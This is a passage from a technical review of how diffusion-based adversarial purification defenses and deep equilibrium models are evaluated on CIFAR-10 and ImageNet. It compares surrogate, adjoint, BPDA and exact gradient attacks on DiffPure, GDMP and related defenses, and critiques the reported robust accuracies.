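$$\hat x = \frac{u_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad u_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,\hat x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s-\sigma^2}\,\hat\varepsilon + \sigma\varepsilon' .$$

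As before, $\alpha$ falls as noise grows, and $\varepsilon'$ is fresh random noise. Setting $\sigma = 0$ gives the DDIM sampler, which adds no new randomness while denoising, and a particular positive $\sigma$ gives the older DDPM sampler, which does. The formula doesn't require $s$ to be $t-1$, so the sampler can skip levels. A jump from level 100 to level 80 takes one call to the network, the same as a jump from 100 to 99.

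### What it did to DiffPure and GDMP

Lee and Kim tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with the bound of 8/255. Their classifier was a WideResNet-28-10, a standard image classifier, which had not been adversarially trained. DiffPure's designers had computed gradients by the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards along the picture's path and reconstructs the intermediate pictures instead of storing them. These gradients are exact in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on the numerical solver. DiffPure's robust accuracy against PGD was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used surrogate gradients.

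For GDMP, whose designers had relied on BPDA, the surrogate used all four rounds of purification but took six denoising steps per round instead of 36. Robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD with the surrogate. BPDA made only 100 updates and PGD made 200, but that difference is unlikely to account for a gap of 51 points.

The surrogate also exposed a flaw in GDMP's guidance towards the incoming image, which BPDA can't exploit because its backward pass skips the purifier.

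| Guidance in GDMP | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Structural similarity gains six points of clean accuracy and, under BPDA, loses almost no robustness, so a designer relying on BPDA would choose it. Under the surrogate attack, that choice removes most of the defense. This is perhaps the best argument for the surrogate attack, because BPDA would have misled even a tester who only wanted to compare designs.

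We can't tell from these results how close the surrogate comes to the exact gradient of the full loop, because Lee and Kim couldn't compute that gradient for either DiffPure or GDMP. They compared the surrogate with BPDA and the adjoint method, both of which greatly overstated robustness on shorter loops where the exact gradient could be computed. ADP, an earlier purifier that takes at most eight steps, had a robust accuracy of 66.91% under BPDA but 33.48% under exact gradients. On a ten-step deterministic version of DiffPure, called the probability flow ODE, the adjoint method overstated robust accuracy by more than 34 points, even though it used the same number of steps as the defender. So a large part of DiffPure's fall probably reflects the failure of the adjoint method, which almost any reasonable gradient would have revealed.

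| Defense | Attacker's gradient | Attacker's steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| | Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| | Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| Probability flow ODE, 10 steps | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47% |
| | Exact | 10 | 35.96% |
| | Surrogate | 4 | 36.41% |

The last two rows are the 2023 paper's only direct comparison between surrogate and exact gradients, and the difference is well within the noise. But the mismatch was mild, since the surrogate used four steps and the defender ten, and the loop had no randomness after the initial noising. For DiffPure itself, the surrogate got stronger each time steps were added, and it was still improving at 20 steps, where memory ran out. This trend suggests that 46.84% was an overestimate, but not by how much. Lee and Kim recommended using the surrogate only when there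 isn't enough memory for the exact gradient.

### Why a few large steps can replace many small ones

An experiment by Li and colleagues helps explain why four steps sufficed for the deterministic loop but lost 16 points on DiffPure. They kept DiffPure's 100 levels of noise, varied the number of steps the defender takes to remove it, and attacked each version with PGD. The standard deviations are about one point.

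| Defender's steps | DDIM robust | DDIM clean | DDPM robust | DDPM clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.41% | 91.80% | – | 17.58% |
| 2 | 41.02% | 91.79% | – | 29.10% |
| 5 | 42.16% | 92.38% | 31.25% | 68.75% |
| 10 | 41.02% | 92.18% | 41.02% | 84.77% |
| 100 | 41.21% | 93.50% | 45.83% | 90.49% |

With DDIM, one step gives the same robust accuracy as 100 steps and nearly the same clean accuracy. Li and colleagues also tested five, two and one DDIM steps under two other ways of bounding the perturbation and found equally small differences.

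Generating an image from pure noise takes many steps because the network has no image to work from at first, whereas a purifier starts with most of the picture intact. At noise level 100 on the usual schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.9, so the picture keeps roughly 95% of its contrast, and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 40 on the 255-level pixel scale. From this noisy picture, the network can make a good guess at the clean one in a single step, and the later steps mainly refine that guess.

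With DDPM, five steps already cost 22 points of clean accuracy. An attacker who used such a loop would be computing gradients on pictures that the classifier often gets wrong before any attack. This isn't a property of DDPM in general, however. In the formula above, the $\sigma$ for DDPM is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_s}{1-\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_s}},$$

which is zero when $s = 0$, because $\alpha_0 = 1$. A single DDPM jump would then return $\hat x$, exactly as DDIM does, and the two samplers would have the same accuracy at one step. They had 17.58% and 91.80%, so Li and colleagues must have used a different few-step version of DDPM. They describe it as one discretization of the stochastic differential equation that DiffPure solves.

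A plain solver for that equation adds noise at every step, and longer steps add more. Noise from the final step stays in the image because no later step removes it. On the usual schedule, I estimate this leftover noise at between one and two levels per pixel value for 100 steps and about 16 levels for four steps, which is twice the attacker's whole budget of 8. If DiffPure's surrogate used the same kind of solver, as its description in terms of step size suggests, the leftover noise could explain why the four-step attack did so badly. It would also mean that an attacker should choose the update rule as carefully as the number of steps.

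The DDIM result supports the surrogate process only indirectly. Li and colleagues changed the defender's loop and computed the gradient through that same loop, so they never tested an attack made on one loop against another. Two loops can be equally robust and still fail on different pictures. To show that a one-step attack carries over, a tester has to create the attack pictures on the one-step loop and test them on the 100-step loop.

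### How much mismatch an attack can tolerate

Lee and Kim did run such tests, using the jump formula for both samplers. They fixed the defender at the largest possible number of denoising steps and varied the attacker's from 1 to 20. With 100 levels of noise, extra steps made the attack slightly stronger. With 200 levels, they sometimes made it weaker, possibly because each additional DDPM step adds a random draw and 20 runs may not average out the randomness. Lee and Kim list reduced randomness as an advantage of the surrogate, but they didn't test whether it explains this result.

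They also did the reverse, holding the attacker at five steps while increasing the defender's. Robust accuracy rose, more with DDPM than with DDIM, and they concluded that extra denoising steps can make a defense more robust. That conclusion is doubtful when the attacker's steps stay fixed, because the attack also matches the defense less closely as the defender adds steps. For DDIM, there is probably little real gain, since the figures in the table above are flat. For DDPM, the gain also appeared when both sides used the same number of steps, up to 20, so mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

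An attack can also use fewer purification passes than the defender, if the defender makes several in succession as GDMP does. When the defender made one or two passes, the attack worked best with the same number, but it worked best with two passes against three and with three against five. Leaving out whole passes stops the loop early, but this does unusually little harm because each pass ends with a fully denoised picture suitable for the classifier. None of these attacks stopped partway through a pass, so the experiments don't compare a coarser loop with an attack on partly denoised pictures.

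An attack that runs more passes than the defense can also be weaker. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Lee and Kim attacked a one-pass defense through one pass and then through two, with a bound of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 19.84% under the one-pass attack and 26.84% under the two-pass attack. Against a two-pass defense, the two-pass attack was stronger, with robust accuracy of 25.00% compared with 27.85% under the one-pass attack.

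The largest mismatch in the paper is in the test of a defense that Lee and Kim proposed. The defense makes eight passes: four with 30 levels of noise, two with 50 and two with 125. It removes the noise one level at a time, for a total of 470 denoising steps, and averages the outcome of ten such runs. Lee and Kim attacked it with six surrogates.

| Passes in the attack | Denoising steps | Robust accuracy |
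|---|---|---|
| 30 levels in 5 steps, 50 in 5, 125 in 5, 125 in 5 | 20 | 56.80% |
| 30 levels in 1 step, 50 in 1, 125 in 10 | 12 | 56.13% |
| 30 levels in 1 step, 50 in 1, 125 in 5 | 7 | 55.82% |
| 125 levels in 5 steps, twice | 10 | 62.73% |
| 125 levels in 10 steps | 10 | 60.16% |
| 125 levels in 5 steps | 5 | 61.60% |

The strongest attack used seven steps. The three surrogates that included a pass at every noise level beat the three that skipped the lighter levels by 3 to 7 points, while extra steps made little difference among attacks of the same type. Passing through every stage of the defense therefore seems to matter more than following each stage closely. This fits the toy loops of the previous section, where a coarser loop worked because it gave the slow part of the process time to act. Still, all six attacks are rough and run far fewer steps than the defense, so the best of them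 may be far from the best possible attack. Lee and Kim reported a robust accuracy of 55.82% for their defense, nine points above DiffPure. Some of that lead could come from the eight-pass loop being harder to imitate in a few steps.

An attacker may also use a different sampler from the defender's. In four comparisons, this always weakened the attack, but only slightly. With 100 noise levels, a DDPM defense kept 44.77% accuracy against DDPM gradients and 46.68% against DDIM gradients. A DDIM defense kept 37.15% against DDIM gradients and 40.51% against DDPM gradients. With 200 levels, the differences were about two points. The standard deviations were one to two points, so each difference alone is hard to distinguish from chance, but all four are in the same direction.

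### How later papers use it

The surrogate process soon became a standard way to test new purifiers. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, which proposes adjusting the amount of noise to each image, used it for every PGD attack while running the defenses in full. The paper reported 47.98% for DiffPure and 36.72% for GDMP without guidance, close to the 46.84% and 38.44% that Lee and Kim reported in 2023. This agreement makes a fluke in the original experiments unlikely, but it doesn't test the approximation itself, because both papers used it.

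The new technique raised robust accuracy by 0.65 points for DiffPure and 0.40 points for the eight-pass defense. Halving the surrogate's steps from 20 to 10 had changed DiffPure's robust accuracy by more than three points, so gains of less than a point can't be confidently attributed to the technique. The 3.58-point gain in DiffPure's clean accuracy doesn't have this problem, because measuring it involves no attack.

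On ImageNet, the attack in the same paper could use at most ten denoising steps per gradient, while DiffPure's loop runs 150. It still cut GDMP's accuracy to 0.39%, and that result is valid despite the coarser loop because the images fooled the full defense. The eight-pass defense kept 42.45% accuracy in the same test, but there the coarseness is a serious problem, since an attack with more steps might have lowered that figure.

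Researchers rarely test how much the result depends on the surrogate's step count. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) proposed a purifier that copies coarse features of the incoming image into the picture at every denoising step. They attacked it with a surrogate and reported a robust accuracy of 59.39%. A coarser loop copies these features fewer times, so the step count could well matter here. They announce an experiment on this question in an appendix but give no result. They concede in the conclusion that accurate gradients remain hard to compute, which makes defenses difficult to evaluate.

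Other researchers avoid the mismatch by shortening the defense. *MANI-Pure* (2025) adds 100 levels of noise but removes them in five steps, and Li and colleagues also defend with five steps in their main experiments. *Keep It Real* (2025), which is mainly about compression-based defenses, attacked a weakened diffusion purifier with nine steps so that the gradient could pass through all of them. This is a sound test of the short defense, but it is weak evidence about a 100-step version unless the two behave alike. The DDIM figures offer some support for that assumption, but the DDPM figures don't.

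*NADD* (2026) also shortens its own defense, using a schedule of 38 noise levels that allows exact gradients. It describes the surrogate as the most precise approximation available when exact gradients are infeasible. It reports 59.52% for its own defense, compared with 55.82% for the eight-pass defense and 46.84% for DiffPure, both copied from the 2023 paper. The comparison favours the other two defenses because they were tested only with a shortened attack, which can overstate robustness but not understate it.

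These papers sometimes call an attack "full-gradient" when it runs fewer steps than the defense, so a reader has to check both step counts. *NADD* cites the 2023 result for GDMP as a "full gradient-based evaluation", and Lee and Kim call their attacks "full-gradient based" in one table, although the gradient for GDMP went through 24 steps of a 144-step loop. By 2026, evaluations such as *AMRM-Pure* (2026) and *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) were computing exact gradients through the whole loop by recomputing intermediate states instead of storing them all. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) keeps memory use constant however many steps the defender runs, so the main reason to attack a coarser loop is now time rather than memory.

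## The case for differentiating through every iteration

A purifier is itself a neural network, so an attacker can try to manipulate both it and the classifier behind it. A change to the picture affects all 100 of DiffPure's denoising steps. The attacker needs the gradient through all of them to work out which change will make the purifier produce a picture that the classifier gets wrong.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that plain backpropagation through every iteration of a diffusion purifier, done correctly, is enough to make it generate adversarial images. They dispute the common view that the purifier moves any input back towards natural images, so that an attacker can at best find a perturbation that survives purification. Researchers who held that view designed special attacks to get around the purifier.

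### Steering the purifier

They support this with a theorem. Let $G(x,\omega)$ be the cleaned picture, where $\omega$ stands for all the random draws in one run, and let $M_y(u)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label for a cleaned picture $u$. The attacker wants to raise

$$Q(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[1 - M_y(G(x,\omega))\big],$$

the probability of a wrong label averaged over runs. In slightly simplified notation, the proof writes the gradient of $Q$ in two ways:

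$$\nabla_x Q = \int \big(1 - M_y(u_\tau)\big)\,\nabla_x p(\tau \mid x)\,d\tau \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\nabla_x M_y(G(x,\omega))\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a path that the picture can take through the denoising steps, $u_\tau$ is the picture at its end, and $p(\tau \mid x)$ is the probability density of that path. In the first expression, the classifier's output for each cleaned picture is fixed, and the attacker changes how often the loop produces each one. In the second, the random draws are fixed, and the attacker changes each cleaned picture. EOT estimates the second expression and, because the two are equal, also the first. An attacker who follows this estimate therefore shifts the purifier's output towards pictures that the classifier mislabels.

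The proof assumes that the purifier and classifier are smooth enough to swap the derivative and the integral, that the random draws don't depend on the image, and that the attacker averages enough runs. It covers plain gradient steps on $M_y$, whereas PGD uses the sign of the gradient and usually a different loss.

The theorem proves less than its wording suggests. Kassis and colleagues write that the attacker modifies the diffusion model's parameters at each step, but the weights never change. Their symbol for the parameters stands for how a fixed network behaves on an input the attacker has altered. They also conclude that the attack targets the purifier rather than the classifier, but this relies on one of two equal expressions, and the other includes the classifier's gradient too. More importantly, the equation holds for any smooth randomized preprocessing, including one so robust that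 no perturbation within the bound could defeat it. Evidence that purification is weak therefore has to come from experiments.

The proof gives a reason to prefer exact gradients. Averaged over enough runs, they point in a direction that increases the attacker's objective for the loop that the attacker differentiates. If that loop is a 20-step surrogate, the proof doesn't show that the same direction increases the objective for the defender's 100-step loop.

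### Exact gradients need a full attack

Li and colleagues compared five attacks on DiffPure, all on CIFAR-10 with the bound of 8/255. Two compute exact gradients by recomputing intermediate states, a technique called checkpointing. Chen and colleagues ran the earlier of these in 2023, and Li and colleagues judge that it made too few updates or averaged too few runs. Their own attack makes 200 updates and averages 20 runs per update.

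| Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Skips the purifier | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues | Exact, with too little optimization | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact, 200 updates of 20 runs | 45.83% |

The exact gradient did worse than the coarse one when it was used sparingly, but better once it had the same 200 updates and 20 runs. Averaging 40 runs gave 45.64% and making 400 updates gave 46.16%, so neither improved the attack further.

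These comparisons are fair only if every row uses the same classifier, and the table in *ADBM* doesn't list which one was used. Lee and Kim reported two surrogate results for DiffPure, 46.84% with the WideResNet-28-10 classifier and 51.13% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. Li and colleagues use the larger one in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, so 51.13% is probably the right figure to compare with their 45.83%. The adjoint result probably comes from the larger classifier too, because Kassis and colleagues list a slightly different figure, 70.64%, for the smaller one. The classifier behind the 53.52% remains uncertain. Using 46.84% as the surrogate result would make the gain from exact gradients look like one point instead of five.

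Even with matching classifiers, the differences are small for samples of 512 pictures. The gap between surrogate and exact gradients is 5.3 points, with a standard error of about three points if the two teams sampled different pictures. The sparing attack did 2.4 points worse than the surrogate, a difference that could easily be chance.

There is better evidence that how an attack uses a gradient matters as much as how accurate the gradient is. Lee and Kim compared PGD with AutoAttack against the same defenses. Against ADP, with exact gradients, robust accuracy was 33.48% under PGD and 59.53% under AutoAttack. Against DiffPure, with surrogate gradients, it was 46.84% under PGD and 63.60% under AutoAttack. Changing the attack but not the kind of gradient therefore changed robust accuracy by 17 to 26 points, several times the difference between surrogate and exact gradients in the table above.

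An attacker with unlimited time would use exact gradients in a full attack. Kassis and colleagues argue that limited time doesn't justify using a surrogate, since attackers can prepare their pictures in advance, and that checkpointing needs less memory than a surrogate does. This is reasonable for someone who wants to fool a classifier with a few pictures, but a tester needs hundreds. On an A100 with 40 gigabytes, their software takes about 17 seconds to compute a gradient averaged over ten runs. At that rate, 200 updates would take nearly an hour per picture, and 512 pictures would take about 20 days. They tested 256 pictures and said they left out error bars because of the computation required. With limited computing time, a tester may have to choose between a few exact gradients and many coarse ones.

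### What the coarse steps cost

Kassis and colleagues also compared their exact gradients with the surrogate on GDMP, using the smaller classifier. They report robust accuracy of 24.53% under the surrogate and 19.53% under exact gradients, although their attack made only 10 updates.

The surrogate figure of 24.53% is slightly off. It equals Lee and Kim's result for GDMP, 24.06%, plus the standard deviation of 0.47 points. The same thing happened with DiffPure, where Kassis and colleagues give the surrogate 48.28% and Lee and Kim reported 46.84% plus or minus 1.44. Correcting the figures only narrows the GDMP gap from 5.0 points to 4.5, but it reverses the DiffPure result. Exact gradients left 48.05%, which Kassis and colleagues count as a narrow win over the surrogate but which is about a point worse than the surrogate's correct figure.

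The exact attack on GDMP also took more computation than Lee and Kim's, although it made only ten updates. Each update averaged over 128 runs, and each run of GDMP has 144 denoising steps, so the attack called the denoising network up to 184,320 times per picture, not counting the recomputation. Lee and Kim's attack made 200 updates, each using 20 runs of 24 steps, for a total of 96,000 calls.

The gap on GDMP may come from leaving its guidance out of the gradient rather than from coarse steps. Kassis and colleagues credit most of their advantage to differentiating through that guidance, which they say no earlier attack had done. If they are right, Lee and Kim's gradient both used coarse steps and omitted guidance, and the 4.5-point gap reflects both defects. Lee and Kim found that guidance made GDMP easier to attack, but this doesn't establish that their gradient included it. Guidance also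 carries the perturbation through the loop on the forward pass, so it could help an attacker who never differentiates through it.

DiffPure has no guidance, so it allows a cleaner test. Kassis and colleagues attacked it with AutoAttack, once with surrogate gradients and once with exact ones. They used the larger classifier with ten runs per prediction, scored by majority vote. Robust accuracy was 43.75% with surrogate gradients and 39.45% with exact ones.

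They call this unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better. But the 4.3-point gap is 11 pictures out of 256, and elsewhere in the paper they dismiss a gap of three pictures as insignificant and call one of about six questionable. The gap is still consistent with the 5.3-point difference between Lee and Kim's result and that of Li and colleagues. Using coarse steps on DiffPure plausibly loses four or five points. On the ten-step deterministic loop that Lee and Kim tested, the surrogate lost less than half a point, so the loss probably depends on how much randomness the loop adds and how many steps the surrogate leaves out.

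### Errors in gradients meant to be exact

An attack can run as many steps as the classifier and still have a worse gradient than a surrogate. Checkpointing has to repeat each step of the forward pass exactly, and Kassis and colleagues found problems in every earlier implementation of it for diffusion purifiers. They wrote a replacement called DiffGrad and checked that every recomputed image matched the one from the forward pass.

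Rounding is one of the problems. Torchsde, a popular solver for stochastic differential equations, converts the noise time into its own number format before counting down. If the checkpointing code tracks the time in ordinary floating-point numbers, the two values diverge, and the backward pass runs the network at slightly wrong times. On one CIFAR-10 image, Kassis and colleagues measured an error of more than 90% of the correct gradient's length once the noise time reached 0.03, and 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1.

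An error of 100% doesn't imply that the gradient is nearly at right angles to the correct one, which is how they interpret it. A gradient of zero would also have an error of 100%, and so would one that pointed in the right direction but was twice the correct length, which wouldn't harm PGD. Their claim that several earlier attacks probably used this solver is also only an inference.

A second problem is that the guidance in GDMP is itself the gradient of a distance. The attacker therefore needs second derivatives, and automatic differentiation software doesn't keep the information for those by default. The distance also depends directly on the incoming image at every step, so the image affects the loss through a second path that basic checkpointing leaves out. On one image, omitting both contributions produced an error with a norm more than 10,000 times that of the correct gradient.

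An error that large is possible only if the incomplete gradient is thousands of times too long. The missing routes must then almost cancel the one the attacker kept, as the fast and slow modes did in the earlier two-mode example, and the signs of the incomplete gradient are unreliable. But a large error on one picture doesn't directly determine robust accuracy. Even if Lee and Kim's attack lacked the guidance gradient, it still reduced GDMP's robust accuracy to 24.06%.

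The best test of the corrections is a repeat of an earlier attack by Liu and colleagues, which also used checkpointing to get exact gradients. In their original test of DiffPure, which scored one purification of each finished picture, AutoAttack left 62.11% robust accuracy, against 48.05% for Kassis and colleagues. The comparison isn't decisive, because the newer attack averaged 128 runs per gradient, far more than the usual 10 to 20, and some of the improvement could come from lower noise. Lee and Kim's AutoAttack result with surrogate gradients, 63.60%, nearly matched Liu and colleagues' result, which also hints that the attack was the limiting factor rather than the gradient.

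Kassis and colleagues then repeated a stricter test by Liu and colleagues, which counts an image as broken if any of 20 purifications fails. This time they used only 20 updates and ten runs per gradient. Robust accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86% for DiffPure and from 40.97% to 10.55% for GDMP. Better averaging can't explain these drops of 25 and 30 points as easily, so faulty gradients are the most likely cause. If so, the faults weakened the attack several times as much as replacing the full loop with a well-implemented surrogate does.

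### A fine loop differentiated in coarse steps

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) developed *DiffHammer*, an attack for purifiers whose runs have different weaknesses. If one perturbation fools half of the runs and a very different one fools the other half, the average gradient may lead to a compromise that fools neither half. They prove that this happens in a simple two-group case when the two best perturbations are far enough apart. Their attack estimates which runs share a weakness and gives those runs more weight. Removing every numerical error would not resolve the conflict between the groups, so the objection applies even to the exact average gradient.

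The DiffHammer paper had to compare its attack with plain PGD to show that the weighting helps, and the code for that comparison had an error. The paper had adopted the surrogate process, but Kassis and colleagues found that the code used large steps only on the backward pass. It denoised in small steps, stored the images, and then differentiated large steps starting from them.

Suppose the stored pictures are at noise levels 100, 95, 90 and so on, and the backward pass jumps 10 levels at a time. It first computes the derivative of a single jump from 100 to 90. That jump lands on a slightly different picture from the one stored at level 90, but the next derivative starts from the stored one. The chain rule requires each step to begin where the previous one ended, so the product of these derivatives is not the gradient of either the fine loop or the coarse one.

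It isn't obvious that this mismatch should ruin an attack. In a linear loop, the derivatives are the same at every state, so the mismatch would do no more harm than a correct surrogate. BPDA's forward and backward passes don't match either, and it can work well. Kassis and colleagues found that on one picture, the error was about as long as the correct surrogate gradient when the large steps were twice the size of the small ones. Part of that difference would exist without the mistake, because a correct surrogate follows a different path and ends at a different cleaned picture.

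The attack results are more informative. Both papers count a picture as robust only if all ten purifications give the correct label. Kassis and colleagues list 36.91% as the original result for plain PGD on DiffPure, but they swapped the DiffPure and GDMP figures. Wang, Fu and colleagues reported that 31.05% of pictures remained robust under plain PGD on DiffPure and 36.91% on GDMP.

| Defense | Attack | Wang, Fu and colleagues | Kassis and colleagues | Fall in points |
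|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 36.72% | 32.81% | 3.9 |
| DiffPure | Plain | 31.05% | 17.19% | 13.9 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 51.95% | 27.73% | 24.2 |
| GDMP | Plain | 36.91% | 7.03% | 29.9 |

The BPDA rows serve as a control because BPDA skips the purifier on the backward pass, so the coding mistake can't affect it. Any fall in those rows must have another cause, and the two evaluations differed in several ways that could explain one. Wang, Fu and colleagues used 512 pictures, up to 150 updates in three restarts, and PGD for the plain attack, while Kassis and colleagues used 256 pictures, up to 100 updates and AutoAttack. By their own account, Wang, Fu and colleagues also ran DiffPure in 20 steps and GDMP in 12 steps per round, whereas Kassis and colleagues kept the original settings of 100 steps and 36 per round.

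For DiffPure, the plain attack improved by ten points more than BPDA did, which is an estimate of what the better gradients contributed. For GDMP, the difference is less than six points even though the total fall is twice as large, so most of the apparent gain could come from the other changes. These estimates are rough because they assume that the other changes help both attacks equally.

Kassis and colleagues argue that DiffHammer's weighting wasn't worth having, because an accurate gradient can already steer the purifier. Their GDMP results support this. In the original tests, DiffHammer beat plain PGD on GDMP by 9.4 points, but with DiffGrad's corrected gradients the plain attack was slightly stronger, and it was nearly nine points stronger under majority vote. The DiffPure results are less clear. DiffHammer originally led by 8.4 points, and with corrected gradients it still led by seven,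 10.16% against 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute this lead to noise, noting that the two attacks differed by three images under majority vote. But the lead could be real, because an attack that concentrates on some of the runs may well break one run in ten more often without breaking a majority.

To save time, the attack in *DiffHammer* backpropagates through one representative run and uses the result for all ten. Wang, Fu and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. Leaving out the purifier's derivative altogether raised DiffPure's average accuracy over the ten runs by 27.4 points. Backpropagating through every run lowered it by only 3.5 points and took roughly ten times as much computation. The faulty code may have affected this comparison. If the result is still valid, an attacker needs some derivative through the loop far more than a separate one for every run.

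### A defense with a missing gradient path

Unlike DiffPure and GDMP, MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the image only to guide the denoising. An attack that doesn't differentiate through the guidance therefore gets no gradient from the classifier's output back to the pixels, however many denoising steps it includes.

According to Kassis and colleagues, this happened in the original evaluation, which reported robust accuracies of 92.67% and 92.26% with the smaller and larger classifiers. They restored the missing derivatives and attacked again with AutoAttack, averaging each gradient over 128 runs. Robust accuracy fell to 2.73% and 4.3%.

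Those two figures also reflect stricter scoring, because a picture counted as broken if even one of its 128 purifications failed. A majority vote over the same number of runs usually gives a defense a higher score than the single run most papers use, yet MimicDiffusion still kept only 25.78% and 27.73%. Scoring can't explain that fall of about 65 points. Coarse steps can't explain it either, because the missing derivatives would have misled an attacker just as badly whether they ran the defender's full loop or a shortened one.

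## The case for attacking intermediate states: deep equilibrium models

MimicDiffusion's original evaluation left a path out of the gradient by mistake. The standard gradient of a deep equilibrium model (DEQ) deliberately omits the whole solver, because the gradient at a fixed point doesn't depend on how the solver reached it. In 2022, Yang and colleagues argued that attacks using this gradient target only the final state, and that a fair test should also attack the solver's intermediate states.

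### A gradient that ignores the solver's path

The series for the fixed-point gradient has infinitely many terms, so a DEQ gets the same result by solving a second fixed-point equation:

$$u^* = J^\top u^* + g, \qquad \nabla_x L = B^\top u^* .$$

The vector $u^*$, called the adjoint, measures how the loss responds to a small change in the state, including the effect of that change on all later repetitions. A separate solver with its own iteration limit finds it. A model described as "8/7" allows up to 8 forward iterations and 7 backward iterations.

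The matrices $J$ and $B$ and the vector $g$ are evaluated at the final state, so the standard gradient doesn't include the intermediate states $z_1, z_2, \dots$ that the forward solver visited. This saves memory, as *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) notes, but Yang and colleagues call it a misalignment between the forward and backward passes. They consider PGD with this gradient only a "gray-box" attack, because the attacker has no access to the intermediate states.

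This objection is weak if the solver converges and the defender reads the label from the final state. Two solvers that reach the same fixed point for every nearby picture have the same output and therefore the same gradient, whatever steps they take. The steps matter if the solver has not converged, or if the defender reads the label from an earlier state. Early readout is easy in a DEQ because all its states have the same shape, so the final layer can label any of them. An ordinary network needs an extra classifier at each exit. Yang and colleagues tested both situations.

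### Two ways to get a gradient at an earlier state

Their first method updates an estimate of the adjoint alongside the forward solver. Let $d_n = f(z_n; x) - z_n$ be the residual after $n$ iterations. Broyden's method keeps a running estimate $M_n$ of the inverse of $J - I$, and takes the step

$$z_{n+1} = z_n - \alpha M_n d_n .$$

It starts from $M_0 = -I$, so its first step is an ordinary damped iteration, and it then corrects $M_n$ according to how the residual changed. The adjoint equation involves nearly the same matrix, so Yang and colleagues reuse $M_n$ instead of running a second solver:

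$$v_n = J_n^\top u_n + g_n - u_n, \qquad u_{n+1} = u_n - \beta M_n v_n, \qquad u_0 = 0 .$$

Here $J_n$ and $g_n$ are evaluated at $z_n$, and $v_n$ is the residual of the adjoint equation. The attacker uses $B_n^\top u_n$ as the gradient at state $n$. The published formula uses $M_n$, although its transpose would be the natural choice because the adjoint equation contains $J^\top$. Yang and colleagues prove that $u_n$ approaches $u^*$ if $M_n is accurate enough. The attack doesn't depend on this convergence, because it needs only a usable estimate at each state.

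The second method takes a state from the solver and unrolls $k$ damped steps from it:

$$\hat z_{n+t} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat z_{n+t-1} + \lambda f(\hat z_{n+t-1}; x), \qquad t = 1, \dots, k, \qquad \hat z_n = z_n .$$

The attacker computes the loss at $\hat z_{n+k}$ and backpropagates through the $k$ steps, treating $z_n$ as a constant. If $n$ is the solver's last iteration, this is the truncated gradient that Geng and colleagues used for training. If $n$ is earlier, the defender generally doesn't compute $\hat z_{n+k}$, because its solver continues from $z_n$ with Broyden steps, while the attacker uses plain damped iterations.

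Either method gives one gradient per state, and the attacker can also average the gradients over all the states. The average can hide disagreement between the gradients, since one large gradient may outweigh several small ones.

### A solver that did not converge

Yang and colleagues trained DEQs on CIFAR-10 with about as many parameters as ResNet-18 and attacked them with ten PGD updates within 8/255. They trained some models with the fixed-point gradient, which the DEQ literature calls "exact", and others with a gradient unrolled from the last state. For adversarial training, they made the attacked images with the same kind of gradient they used to train the model. The table gives the robust accuracy of the final state.

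| Gradient used in training | Iterations | PGD, fixed-point gradient | PGD, unrolled gradient | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point | 8/7 | 79.97% | 37.07% | 5.95% |
| Fixed-point | 18/20 | 39.92% | 40.00% | 47.20% |
| Fixed-point | 30/30 | 41.51% | 37.12% | – |
| Fixed-point | 50/50 | 37.29% | 36.70% | – |
| Unrolled | 8/7 | 48.03% | 42.67% | 45.34% |

The first row is the DEQ whose relative error never fell below 0.75. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 78.24%, so PGD with the fixed-point gradient made it slightly more accurate. With 1,000 updates instead of ten, its accuracy was 80.10%. A tester who relied on this gradient would have reported a nearly perfect defense, although Square Attack, which only queries the classifier, fooled the DEQ on most pictures.

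The fixed-point formula fails here because it applies to a state that the solver never reached, and even the sign of its gradient can be wrong. Suppose a loop repeats $z_{n+1} = 1.5z_n + x$ from zero. Its fixed point is $-2x$, so the formula gives a gradient of $-2$. But the state moves away from that point and is about $49.3x$ after eight iterations, so an attacker using the formula would darken a pixel that should be brightened. Broyden's method would find the fixed point of this loop almost at once, but it had not found one after eight iterations on the real network.

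In the toy loop, unrolling the last five iterations gives a gradient of about 13.2. This has the right sign but misses 73% of the total, because the early iterations matter most in a growing loop. Something similar may explain why the unrolled attack did much better than the formula on the real network but still left 37.07% of pictures correctly labelled. The attack treated the solver's last state as constant, although that state also depended on the image. In a network with many modes, the part of the gradient this leaves out can have the opposite sign, as in the earlier two-mode example. The unrolled steps may also have led to a state quite unlike the defender's, which can't happen in a settled loop. More optimization barely helped, as 1,000 updates lowered accuracy only to 36.39%.

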